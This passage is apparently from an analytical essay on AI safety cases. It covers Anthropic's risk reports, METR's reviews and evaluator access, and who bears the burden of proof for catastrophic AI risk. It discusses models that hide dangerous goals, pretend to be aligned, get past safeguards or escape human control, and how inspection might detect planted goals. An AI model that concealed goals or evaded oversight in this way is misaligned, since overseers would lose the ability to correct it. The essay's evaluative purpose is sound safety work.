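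The report's words are also hard to compare with a numerical limit. Anthropic calls strong covert abilities "unlikely", severe hidden misalignment "very unlikely", and safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if that misalignment exists. One reader might take these to mean 20%, 2% and 60%. The chance that a model has both the abilities and the misalignment and gets past the safeguards is then 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.4, or 1 in 625. Another reader might replace the first two figures with 5% and 0.1%, which gives 1 in 50,000. If the model is in use for a year, the first risk is far too high by the UK nuclear standard, while the second is tolerable.

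MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* asks developers who think the risk is acceptable to put numbers on that belief, so that others can criticise it. The request is fair even though the numbers would be rough, because a developer who must choose between a risk of 1 in 625 and a risk of 1 in 50,000 has to explain the choice.

### What the reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of these reports. It agreed with the February report's overall rating but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments (METR, 2026). It also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested that they might have missed more. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

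That record is useful evidence about Opus 4.6, but this kind of evidence comes too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. The developer also can't rely on it for a system that could do irreversible harm in its first week.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had changed this threshold since its previous report. It may have had good reasons, but a threshold gives outsiders less assurance if the company can change it.

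*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a different criticism, from the field of safety assurance. It proposes rebuilding AI safety cases using methods from other safety-critical fields, and applies this approach to a safety case about models that pretend to be aligned.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk about checking safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. She wants investigators to form hypotheses and find evidence for or against them, as other scientists do, and to publish as much of the evidence as they can. Her view fits the calculation above, since no reviewer can verify a claim that something is "somewhat likely".

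### Who gets to look inside?

Outside reviewers can see only what a company shows them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it didn't do so or remove anything.

METR's access then improved. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would get access much like that of employees, and that the company could not veto their reports. For the November review, Anthropic shared extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still remove confidential details, but METR could disclose the removals and whether they mattered to the findings. Also in November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce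 and Goodfire. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

These arrangements are an improvement because an evaluator with such access can look for evidence that the company didn't think to mention. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* found the August report moderately reassuring, assuming that Anthropic hadn't silently left out the worst, which an embedded evaluator can check.

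But the companies still choose their evaluators and decide how much access to give them. METR also works with both companies, so a problem that its methods miss could be missed in both assessments. This is one reason Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence, so that other scientists can judge whether an evaluator was careless or too friendly to the company. Publication would also help rival companies, which often learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public reports.

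### What would fill the gaps?

Even a convincing safety case covers only one system, in a stated use, for a limited time. Anyone who argues that lasting peace is likely needs evidence for several further steps.

| Missing step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Developers slow down when a model crosses a limit, even if rivals don't | Developers keep crossing their limits or loosening them |
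| Choice of the peaceful equilibrium | People and AI systems keep agreements that they could profitably break | Either side breaks agreements when it expects to get away with it |
| Durability | Good conduct and human oversight last through many generations of stronger models | Misconduct grows with ability, or people can no longer replace the systems they rely on |
| Goals | Inspectors reliably find bad goals that researchers have planted in a model | Inspectors miss planted goals, or a model that passed inspection turns out to have been pretending |

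The evidence on feasibility is mixed. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly, although it had raised its estimate of the risk and was holding back its strongest model. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that in October the company told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies tell investors about many risks that never materialise, so this admission is weak evidence by itself. A costly pause that lasted while competitors caught up would be much stronger evidence that it is feasible to slow down.

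Researchers could study the second step by making small, enforceable agreements with AI systems. For example, they might promise a system computing time for its own project if it reports its mistakes honestly, then check whether both sides keep their promises. Early success would show that such agreements can work, but researchers would also need cases in which the system believed it could gain a great deal by breaking its word.

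It is hard to test whether good conduct will last, because there have been so few generations of models. A developer may have millions of conversations with each generation, but needs to know whether the next will behave as well as the last. If we treat each generation as one independent trial, five good ones in a row give a 95% upper bound of about 45% on the chance that the next will go wrong, and ten give a bound of about 26%. An explanation of why good conduct should last as models become more capable could reduce the uncertainty more than another good result.

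People can also test whether they are becoming too dependent on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest studying whether giving AI more autonomy weakens oversight, and whether relying on it leaves institutions with fewer ways to replace it. A hospital could switch off its AI systems for one day each year and see how well the staff could still treat patients. If the staff did worse each year, that would count against coexistence in the full sense, even if the AI behaved perfectly.

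Evidence about goals may have to come from inside the model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and inspectors have found 90% of the goals that researchers planted in similar models. If the inspectors never raise false alarms and find nothing in this model, the chance falls to about 1.1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would require them to catch about 99.9% of such goals. By the 3/n rule, they would have to find roughly 3,300 planted goals without a miss to show that they could do this. Even that might not be enough, because goals that arise by accident in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

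Optimists and pessimists about coexistence should both say in advance which results would change their minds. Optimists make their view untestable if they count good conduct as proof of friendliness and dismiss bad conduct as a technical fault. Pessimists do the same if they treat good conduct as pretence and accept no inspection as reliable.

### Who has to prove it?

If there is too little evidence to show whether the risk is small or large, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof.

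Cappelen and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who doubt the danger. Doubters often dismiss stories of destruction as speculative, but their own stories of how humanity will survive may be just as speculative. That is a good reply to someone who treats safety as the default, but it doesn't make the stories of destruction any more probable.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why people wouldn't intervene, adapt or survive somewhere, and must support each step separately. Severe disruption need not cause extinction, because humans live in many places and circumstances. This is a fair standard for a claim that extinction is likely, but it is too demanding as a condition for taking precautions, because by the time anyone could prove every step, it might be too late to act.

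People who want to build AI can also argue that anyone who would restrict a useful technology should have to justify doing so. Delaying a technology that would save lives also leads to deaths. Suppose advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, and a disaster would kill 8 billion people. If we count only people alive today, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.125 percentage points, or 1 in 800. If we also count future generations, a much smaller reduction would be enough. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore explain how people would use the time to reduce the risk.

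The burden of proof should probably depend on what a system can do. The makers of a translation program shouldn't have to prove that it won't cause extinction. But a company that builds a system capable of overpowering its safeguards should have to show that the risk is acceptably low, because it has most of the evidence, takes much of the profit and exposes everyone else to the risk. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to decide what "acceptably low" means. A capability threshold could mark the point at which the burden shifts to the developer.
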